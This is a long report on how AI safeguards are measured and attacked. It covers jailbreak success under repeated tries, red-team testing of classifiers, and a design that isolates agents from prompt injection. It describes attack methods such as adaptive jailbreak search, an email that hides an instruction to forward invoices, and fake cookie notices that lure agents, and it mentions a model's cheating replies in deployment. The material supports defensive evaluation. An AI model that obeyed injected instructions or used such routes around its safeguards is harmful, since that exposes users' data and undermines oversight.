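An attacker who learns between tries can have a better than 63% chance of success. The formula gives the hundredth prompt the same chance as the first, but by then this attacker has seen 99 refusals and may have worked out what the filter misses. The certificate does not guarantee that this attacker's chance of success stays below 100%.

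### Why repeated attempts follow power laws

In 2024, John Hughes and colleagues repeatedly tried 159 harmful requests on several leading models. They found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of tries, N. Once most requests have succeeded, this quantity nearly equals the share that haven't, so that share shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−b) for some constant b.

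This is odd, because for any single request the chance that every try fails is (1 − p)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the requests individually and found that each did follow an exponential. The power law appears only in the average, because easy requests succeed early and the remaining ones are increasingly hard, so overall progress keeps slowing. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is.

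For example, suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 2%, which gives b = 1. After 100 tries, every attempt has failed for 43% of goals. That share falls to 5% after 1,000 tries and 0.5% after 10,000. If every goal had p = 1%, the share would be 37% after 100 tries but only 0.004% after 1,000.

When b is 1, halving the remaining share takes twice as many tries, and when b is 0.5 it takes four times as many. Some goals may have p equal to zero, and no number of tries from the same source will achieve them. By contrast, Hughes and colleagues found that attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request succeeded against this model within the allowed number of tries, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average.

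### Extrapolating from few tries to many

Testers may be able to run only 100 tries per goal when an attacker can run 1,000. If they estimate each p from the share of tries that succeeded and put it into the formula, they can miss goals that the attacker is likely to achieve. A goal with p = 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 tries, in which case the tester would predict that it never succeeds. In 1,000 tries, it has more than a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

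Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, to the spread of p across goals. If α is the fitted parameter that describes the curve near zero, their main estimate is

share of goals unbroken after N tries = share unbroken after n tries × (n/N)^α.

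If 40% of goals are unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 16% should remain unbroken after 1,000. Feng and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of attack, model and automated judge. Their predictions for 1,000 tries, based on data from 100, were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method, which never overestimated the success rate. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded less often than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth, so ranking attacks by single-try success can mislead a defender.

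Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had earlier recommended fitting a beta distribution instead of the more common straight line through success rates on logarithmic axes. Those success rates are calculated from the same tries, so they aren't independent, and the power law the line assumes may appear only after more tries than the tester can run.

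Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that there is no fixed exponent. In attacks on small open models using 400 harmful requests, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. An exponent fitted to the early tries would then predict too many unbroken goals later, making the model look safer than it is. Biroli instead models p with a distribution close to log-normal, which has fewer extremely hard goals than a beta distribution. When fitted to at most 100 tries and extended to 10,000, it was off by a factor of about 1.2 in the unbroken share on two models, compared with factors of about 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta fit.

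Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually becomes an exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. Once only the hardest request is left, the average must follow that request's exponential curve. In Biroli's data, the change came later when there were more requests.

Measured failure rates also depend on the automated judge. A human audit of one model's answers found that only 14% of those flagged by Biroli's main judge were harmful. Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make such mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, 1,000 attempts will produce at least one false "success" for 63% of the goals on which the model never fails.

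A better curve can't fully solve the extrapolation problem. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n tries per goal reveal only n moments of the distribution of p (the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ), even with unlimited goals. Success over N tries depends on N moments, so when N exceeds n, the remaining moments come from the fitted curve. With one try per goal, the company learns only the average of p, so the range for 100 tries runs from 1% to 63%. A second try adds the average of p², which is the share of goals for which both tries succeed. If that share is one in 1,000, the range narrows only to between 10% and 60%.

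These forecasts can help a company decide how much testing to do, but a certificate for 1,000 tries needs tests with 1,000 tries. The forecasts also assume that every try at a goal has the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues say this assumption excludes jailbreakers who adapt their prompts as they go.

### A certified judge faces 100 tries

Jawad and colleagues tested several of their judge prompts, all running on gpt-4o-mini, against repeated attempts. They picked 30 attacks at random from the BIPIA test set, prepared a fixed set of variants for each, and used the same variants against every judge. An attack counted as missed after N tries if any of its first N variants passed.

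Two uncertified system prompts from ordinary optimisers missed 80% of the attacks, one by 40 tries and the other by 100. The prompt that the adaptive procedure had certified at a 10% miss rate missed no more than 7% through 100 tries, even though its certificate covered only a single query.

The most likely reason is that the certified prompt was much stricter. On single tries it missed 2% of the test attacks, while the two uncertified prompts missed 37% and 33%. It also blocked 42% of harmless documents, compared with 12% and 10%. An uncertified prompt that blocked as much might have done just as well.

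Strictness explains only part of this result. If every variant of every attack had an independent 2% chance of passing, about 87% of the attacks would have got through within 100 tries. Only 7% did, or two attacks out of 30, so the misses must have been concentrated in a few attacks, as in the lower rows of the table above. The uncertified prompts also did better than independence would suggest. With an independent 33% chance per try, nearly every attack would have got through within about a dozen tries. These comparisons are rough because the single-try rates come from the original attacks, and the variants may be easier or harder to catch.

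Thirty attacks are also too few for a certificate. With two successes in 30, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the success rate is about 20%, twice the certified level. Jawad and colleagues fixed the variants in advance, so the test does not cover attackers who choose each variant after seeing the decision on the previous one.

### Forecasting the worst query in a deployment

A chatbot can also fail when many people send it one query each, because a billion queries may include one that produces a harmful answer even if none did in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how bad the worst of these queries will be. A chatbot's answers are partly random, so a query it refused in testing may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and estimate it by sampling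 many answers or by computing the probability the model gives to a particular harmful text.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in a test sample.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the share 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use.

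The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores behave this way.

Suppose the company tests 1,000 queries. The tenth highest elicitation probability is one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the highest is one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). To keep the arithmetic simple, the line goes through just these two points. The exponent then shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Here it falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, so the next two values are 2.67 and 1.78. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one harmful answer if someone finds the worst query and sends it 100 times.

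| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst | Success if repeated 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 19% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 81% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few highest scores. If the worst tested query had a probability of three in 10,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 1.7% to 6.1%.

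Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, used between 100 and 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and compared the forecasts with the results for up to 90,000 others. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The baseline assumes the scores follow a normal distribution.

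| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, although 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. A smaller test sampled complete answers and counted any that contained a key piece of information. Its average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

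*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts when it uses 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict results on the other 70%. But the set consists of 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each, so a random split puts versions of almost every request in both parts. Real deployments include requests that nobody tested in any form.

### Do future queries resemble past ones?

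The extreme-value forecast assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often represent future ones. They acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to the model, but they studied only adversaries who don't.

The hope seems reasonable for ordinary traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. Most of the 60 predictions were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The largest error for the newest model was a factor of 21, for a type of cheating predicted in 1.7 replies per 100,000 that occurred in 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the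 real product, such as how the model's tools behaved. With a perfect simulation, changes in the conversations would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5.

Those predictions concern average rates, however, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this kind of simulation loses precision when a behaviour is rare enough. The worst query is harder to forecast than the average. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method of Jones and colleagues to forecast the highest probability that a reply to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

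Forecasts can be too low because the test sample happens to lack a rare type of input. If one attack in 1,000 belongs to an especially dangerous family, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none, while 10,000 attacks in use will include about ten. If the scores of the other attacks carry no information about that family, no forecasting method can infer its danger from them. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrain the model so that its worst scores stay closer to the line. In a game where a small model had to protect a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

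They also prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence and earth mover's distance and still have worst scores that differ by any amount, given enough queries. A limit on distribution shift that protects the average miss rate may therefore give no protection to a forecast of the worst query.

### Defining the attacker before calibrating

Before calibrating, a company that wants to limit the risk per attacker has to decide how many tries an attacker gets, who counts as one attacker, and what share of attackers may succeed. For example, it might promise that at most 1% of attackers will succeed within 100 prompts.

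The company can then treat each simulated attacker as one calibration example. It draws goals at random, generates 100 prompts for each by a fixed procedure, and counts an attacker as successful if any of the prompts passes. The Clopper–Pearson bound applies as before, so if none of 299 simulated attackers succeeds, the company can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of attackers simulated this way would succeed. The bound holds however much difficulty varies between goals and however strongly an attacker's tries are correlated, because the company directly measures whether any of the 100 prompts passes.

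Alternatively, the company could certify a much lower miss rate per prompt. The success rate over 100 tries is at most 100 times the miss rate per try, so a limit of 0.01% per prompt keeps the success rate at or below 1% if every try follows P. Certifying that limit takes about 30,000 independently drawn attacks without a miss. Testing whole attackers takes nearly as many filter runs, 29,900, but only 299 independently drawn goals.

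The number of tries assumed per attacker should come from evidence about real attackers, unless the company can enforce it with rate limits. If the company assumes 100 prompts but 2% of attackers send more, it has to add 2 percentage points to its upper bound on the share of attackers who succeed, because any of that 2% might succeed after the 100th prompt.

"One attacker" should mean everyone who shares results, not one account. Someone with ten accounts has 1,000 tries, and so does a group of ten friends working on the same goal. If 1,000 separate attackers each have a 1% chance of success, about ten will succeed. To keep the chance of even one success below 5%, the company would need a limit of 0.005% per attacker. Verifying that limit would take about 60,000 simulated attackers without a success.

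The company should report the success rate per try and per attacker, along with the number of tries. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also recommends stating how similar the tries were to one another and what testers did after an early success. Suppose tries at half of all goals always get past the filter and tries at the other half never do. Testers who stop at the first success make one try at each easy goal and 100 at each hard one, so they record one success in every 101 tries. The reported success rate would be about 1% per try, even though the filter lets half of all attackers through.

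A limit per attacker still covers only the simulated procedure, and attackers who respond to the filter's decisions may exceed it.

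## What happens when testers adapt to the defence

The company can pay people to attack its filter, a practice known as red teaming, to find out how well it works against people who respond to its decisions. Red teamers read each refusal, change their approach and try again, so they can find weaknesses that no sample of older prompts would reveal. But their prompts don't come from a stated distribution, so the company can't use the results to compute a Clopper–Pearson bound on the filter's miss rate. The results also depend on the testers' skill and effort.

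### Why fixed attacks aren't enough

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. Developers who test only against known attacks can tailor a defence to them, often unintentionally, by adjusting it until the attacks fail.

Attackers can defeat a filter even when its scores are hidden. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that knowing only whether each prompt was blocked was enough to defeat two deployed filters. The attack required skilled researchers and a very large number of queries. Companies can detect blocked queries, so banning accounts after repeated blocks makes such an attack harder.

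### Setting the terms in advance

Before a test, the company must decide how much to show the testers. Testers who see only the chatbot's replies have the same view as ordinary outsiders. Those with more access can find the same weaknesses sooner, which is useful because a test lasts weeks while a deployed filter may face attackers for years. OpenAI gave AISI's testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that testers could probe the others separately.

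Testing each layer of safeguards separately can reveal a weakness that the complete system hides. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one OpenAI model under several safeguard settings. With the biological classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with full production safeguards refused throughout, so a test of the finished product alone would have missed the gap. However, the updated version got its perfect score on the same test that had exposed the problem, so the score is weaker evidence of how it would handle new requests.

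In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the testers disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results indicate what an attacker would gain by getting past them, but not how hard that is.

The company should record the testers' hours, queries and pay separately. In 40 hours, a tester who writes prompts by hand might send 500, while one with a program might send 500,000. Pay affects who takes part and when they give up. If the company bans ordinary users after 50 blocked prompts but exempts testers, the test doesn't show how well the bans work. The filter's threshold must stay at a level the company would accept in normal use, because a filter that blocks everything would pass any red-team test.

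Everyone also has to agree beforehand on what counts as success. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. A written criterion could have settled in advance whether such information counts.

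Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it describes as an early draft. According to Quartz (2026), the scale has four parts: how much capability an attacker gains, how wide a range of tasks the gain covers, how easily someone could use the jailbreak to cause harm, and how easily someone could discover it. Of these, a red-team test can most directly measure ease of discovery, by recording how long testers took to find the jailbreak.

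Finally, the company needs a stopping rule. Suppose testers have a 50% chance of finding a filter's weakness in each month-long round, and the company patches each jailbreak they find without removing the underlying weakness. There is a 94% chance that they find nothing in at least one of the first four rounds. If the company stops there and publishes only that round's result, the filter looks secure although the weakness remains. To prevent this, the company can set the hours, queries and number of rounds in advance, report every round, and count any change to the filter as the start of a new test.

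### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of this kind at Anthropic, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Their system has one filter for users' prompts and another that checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway. They trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", their term for a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

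The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work on the vast majority of harmful queries in a domain. Sharma and colleagues focused on these because a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need many detailed answers and couldn't check whether they were right.

They invited 405 people, including experienced red teamers, through a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many they got answered.

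Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs, calibrated with participants' own reports. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of more than 3,000 hours is therefore conservative, but the number of hours without a jailbreak is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

An automated grader compared each answer with a list of specific details that a harmful answer would contain, and gave a point for each match. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it produced answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. No report met this standard. Nobody got more than six answers with detail similar to an unrestricted model's. Participants did extract some harmful information, which may be all an attacker with a single question needs.

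One report at first seemed to have succeeded, but an investigation found that a software error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this against the classifiers, which had worked as intended. But a real attacker could have used the error, so a guarantee for a deployed chatbot has to account for such failures.

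The filter in this test was a prototype that refused far too many prompts for normal use. Sharma and colleagues found that a later version, focused on chemical weapons, increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. This version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. But those attempts were automated, and the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the stricter prototype.

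### A second generation of filters

Later testers broke a more usable version of the same design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection and asked red teamers to get answers to eight questions. The red teamers found four jailbreaks that answered all eight with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model, after 27 hours on average by their own account. The prototype had withstood thousands of hours of testing, but the two systems differed in their models, thresholds and questions, so the comparison doesn't show why the later one failed.

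Cunningham and colleagues then tried three improvements. The first was an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with its prompt. The second was a two-stage system, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes suspicious conversations to a better one. The third and final system uses a probe of the model's internal states for the first stage and combines a probe with a separate classifier for the second.

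Because the systems received different amounts of testing, the paper compares them by the number of high-risk jailbreaks per query. A high-risk jailbreak answers more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Queries | Per million queries | Mean time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 27 hours (the four that answered everything) |
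| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 100 hours (the one that answered everything) |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 33 hours (all high-risk jailbreaks) |

The exchange classifier's rate is about half that of the earlier design, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally weak and discoveries were independent, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about 25% of the time. Discoveries aren't independent, though, since a tester who finds one weakness may get several jailbreaks out of it.

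Cunningham and colleagues report that more than 1,700 hours of red teaming on the final system produced the lowest rate of discovery of all the systems, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in detail comparable to an unrestricted model's. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic and needed about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. The finding about jailbreaks uses a stricter definition of attacker success than the earlier design's test, which required only half the detail. A jailbreak that answered every question at 60% of full detail would have counted as universal in the earlier comparison but wouldn't contradict this finding.

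Detail is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. Two attacks on the earlier design reduced a model's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other, so many of the answers an attacker received would have been wrong. A grader that looks for expected details may miss these errors. But a company can't rely on this loss of accuracy for protection, because it differed widely between the two attacks and a new attack might preserve more of the model's ability.

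### Comparing models by the cost of an attack

Outside testers can't always see a developer's safeguards, but they can run the same attacks against several products. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this for the research organisation FAR.AI in June and July 2026. They assembled 1,000 attacks by randomly combining mostly public techniques, and one experienced red teamer specified 500 more. They finalised these attacks before the main runs and didn't change them in response to a model's answers.

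Each attack went through up to three rounds in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

1. Try the attack on eight harmful requests, and continue if it succeeds on at least half.
2. Try it on 24 others, with the same condition.
3. Run it on all 72 requests in the domain, and call it universal if it succeeds on at least 75%.

The test had a fixed number of attacks and fixed conditions for continuing, so it had a clear stopping rule. The table shows how many attacks were universal in at least one domain and the average cost of finding one by random search.

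| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreaks for two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they estimate with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak in any one domain, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. The corresponding estimates range from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks for Grok 4.5, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The exception was biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

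The $14,200 figure applies to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and searches the same pool at random. None of 1,000 random draws was a universal jailbreak, so the 95% upper bound on the share of universal jailbreaks in the pool is about 0.3%. The pool has more than 100 million combinations, so it could still contain some 300,000 of them. Someone who knows which combinations to try could find one much sooner than a random search would. An expert's attack was 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Grok 4.5, and 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

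Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models but take far more resources to run. They therefore present their test as a minimum standard that identifies models that are easy to break. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to an adaptive attacker.

### When the grader makes mistakes

The test produced too many answers for people to read them all, so Timm and colleagues used a language model to grade them. To check the grader, they had human red teamers label 600 answers. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that weren't real jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were.

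Such a grader can easily miss a universal jailbreak, though it rarely reports a false one. If it missed 23.6% of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology, where it missed 33%, even an attack that always worked would score about 67%. The actual miss rate must vary between attacks, because expert-designed attacks passed the threshold in biology against an earlier version of Grok. But some of the reassuring results in biology may be due to the grader missing successful responses.

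The grader's miss rate is unknown for the two companies whose models resisted every attack, because the 200 labelled answers from Claude and GPT models contained no real jailbreaks. Human labellers had originally marked five attacks on GPT-5.5 as successful. The grader had rejected all five, and a blind second review overturned those labels. That review covered only answers on which the grader and the first human label disagreed, so it could correct human mistakes that counted against the grader, but not cases in which both were wrong.

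The company can reduce this problem by having people label a random sample of the answers that its grader marks as harmless. For a red-team test, it should also review the best attempts by hand, because a single overlooked success would change the result.

### Tests before and after release

Recent models resist known attacks better than their predecessors. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also repeats jailbreaks found in earlier tests to make sure they no longer work, and runs new rounds of automated red teaming. The new rounds are necessary because repeating old jailbreaks only detects old weaknesses that have come back.

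Fable 5, an Anthropic model, shows how quickly evidence about safeguards can change after release. A public bug bounty had collected about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. SC Media reported that it produced no universal jailbreaks, but did produce two jailbreaks that worked only on particular tasks. In a separate test, an automated attacker had 400 turns and could go back a step whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, although Anthropic said that most of the tasks were simpler than real cyberattacks.

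Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Within weeks, the US government imposed export controls because of a newly reported jailbreak technique, and Anthropic had to withdraw the model. Anthropic restored it at the start of July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

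The bounty result can still accurately describe what its participants found. The 99% figure measures only how well the classifier blocks one known technique. An attacker can repeat that technique until it works or switch to another.

In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the next version, Fable 5.1, and that the model's classifiers would continue to block some harmless requests as a precaution. By mid-November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. FAR.AI's July results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't automatically apply to either, because a new model or classifier may fix old weaknesses and introduce new ones.

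### What finding no jailbreak proves

If the company's red team finds nothing, the company can claim only that these testers, with this access and this much effort, didn't meet the success criterion against this version of the filter. A jailbreak may still exist. In a bug bounty on Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system, participants sent 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that made the system answer every question in nearly full detail. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

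More testing hours don't necessarily make the statement much stronger. Red teamers tend to begin with techniques from the same public sources, so 400 participants aren't 400 independent tests. Once they run out of ideas, another 1,000 hours may add little, whereas one person with an unusual background could succeed in a day. The company therefore gains more from varying the testers' skills and tools than from extending a test with the same group.

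The company can make a statistical claim about testers if it counts each one as a single observation, as with simulated attackers. If it picks 299 people at random from a large pool of security researchers, gives each 40 hours to work alone, and none succeeds, the usual 1% bound applies to that pool under the same conditions. However, people who want to build a weapon may differ from the pool in skill and persistence, and they can work together for longer than 40 hours. A bug bounty doesn't support this kind of bound, because its volunteers aren't a random sample from a defined group.

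### Is greater effort a security gain?

Defenders can reply that a filter can be useful even if it can be broken. Many people who would misuse a chatbot have little skill or patience, and a filter that takes an expert weeks to break will stop most of them. A longer attack also gives the company more chances to notice and ban the attacker's accounts. On this view, the rise from about $100 to more than $14,200 for a universal chemical jailbreak is a real gain, even if the stronger model can still be jailbroken.

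The argument is sound for attackers who work alone on a limited budget, but it is weaker when attackers share jailbreaks, because only the first has to pay to find one. If finding a jailbreak costs $14,200 and 1,000 people use it before the company blocks it, the cost is about $14 each. The company can limit how many people use a new jailbreak by finding and blocking it quickly, so the time it takes to block a jailbreak after its discovery matters as much as the time attackers need to discover it.

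The public also benefits less than a single developer does. Timm and colleagues point out that someone refused by one model can try another, and in July 2026 a universal jailbreak for one leading model cost $58 to find. An attacker has no reason to spend more on a better-defended model unless it can do something dangerous that the less-defended one can't.

Hours of human work may also become a poor measure of effort as attackers automate more of the search. A filter that takes a person 100 hours to break might take a program one night. The company should therefore repeat its tests with the best automated tools available and report the number of queries and the computing costs alongside the human hours. Estimating how many likely attackers could make that effort then requires evidence about the attackers as well as the filter.

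## Limits enforced outside the model for every input

No prompt, however clever, can make an assistant delete an email if its software has no delete function. Unlike a red-team result, this guarantee doesn't depend on the testers' skill, and unlike the 1% certificate, it doesn't depend on how prompts are distributed. Let T(x) be the set of actions that the system carries out on input x, and let F be a set of forbidden actions. The guarantee is that

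T(x) and F have no member in common, for every input x.

Limits enforced outside the model apply to every input because ordinary software controls which of the model's requests are carried out, whatever the model produces. Certificates for small edits also cover every input in a set, but the set has to be small because they limit how the model itself behaves.

The simplest control is a permission list of the tools and files the system may use. It is rarely enough on its own. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an assistant with permission to send email can still send confidential data in a plausible-looking message. Developers therefore also keep text written by outsiders away from the component that chooses actions, and track where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.

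### One request to an email assistant

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which applies these ideas to AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to find the delivery date in a supplier's latest email and send it to Julie, but an attacker has hidden an instruction in that email to forward Alice's invoices to a stranger. Based on the description of CaMeL in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026), the request would take four steps.

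1. A "privileged" model reads Alice's request but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the supplier's email, extracts the date and sends it to Julie.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To extract the date, it passes the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter labels this value with its source and with the people who may read it.
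4. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model. Even if that model follows the instruction, it can only return a value, and the interpreter can reject anything that isn't a date. Another assumption in the table is that the assistant can open only Alice's mailbox and has no delete function.

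| Outcome | Can text in the email cause it? | Can Alice's own prompt cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant opens another employee's mailbox | No | No |
| The assistant deletes an email | No | No |
| A stranger receives the invoices | No | Yes, unless a policy forbids it |
| The date goes to someone other than Julie | No | Yes |
| Julie receives the wrong date | Yes | Yes |

If Alice had asked the assistant to send the date to an address given in the email, the attacker could have supplied the address. The program would still have run as written, and only the policy in step 4 could have stopped the message.

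### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's central property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can take only the steps in a program that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text may affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch.

Dongol (2026) writes in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that CaMeL's security is argued from its design and has no formal proof. Dongol used the proof checker Isabelle/HOL to prove a theorem about a simpler defence, called a fence. When an agent first reads untrusted text, the fence permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. Under the theorem, whatever the agent's plan, an agent exposed to injected instructions then reveals nothing about the user's data that it wouldn't reveal if it ignored them.

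The theorem holds even if the model obeys any injected instruction, but it assumes that each instruction triggers a single tool call and that the moments at which the model obeys don't depend on the user's secrets or on earlier refusals. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. A fence also stops an agent from sending a reply after reading an email, even when its task requires one.

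Asking for the user's approval keeps that ability, but the user has to approve the exact message. If Alice approves only the use of the email tool, an injected instruction can use up her approval by sending private data before her own reply goes out.

### The share of tasks still completed

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, with comparable task performance. Later tests found a larger drop in performance. Nikolaou and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks without any attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49. In 22 others the program didn't do what the user wanted, and security policies blocked most of the remaining 26.

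CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. On another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

CaMeL reduced task completion much more for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Its privileged model has to write the whole program without seeing the screen, so it must plan for every pop-up and unexpected page. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, took 109 tasks that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection. With CaMeL, the agent solved 28% of them in a single try. The paper's headline figure of 57% counts a task as solved if any of five tries succeeded.

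### Attacks outside the property

Foerster and colleagues also showed how an attacker can exploit a program's existing branches. Many of their programs include a step that closes cookie notices. An advertisement that imitates such a notice can get the agent to click on it, which opens the attacker's website. The agent has followed its program exactly, so control-flow integrity still holds. Policies on data are hard to apply here because a click at the same coordinates could log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on the screen. Foerster and colleagues left such policies out and tried two cross-checks instead, but their attacks got past both.

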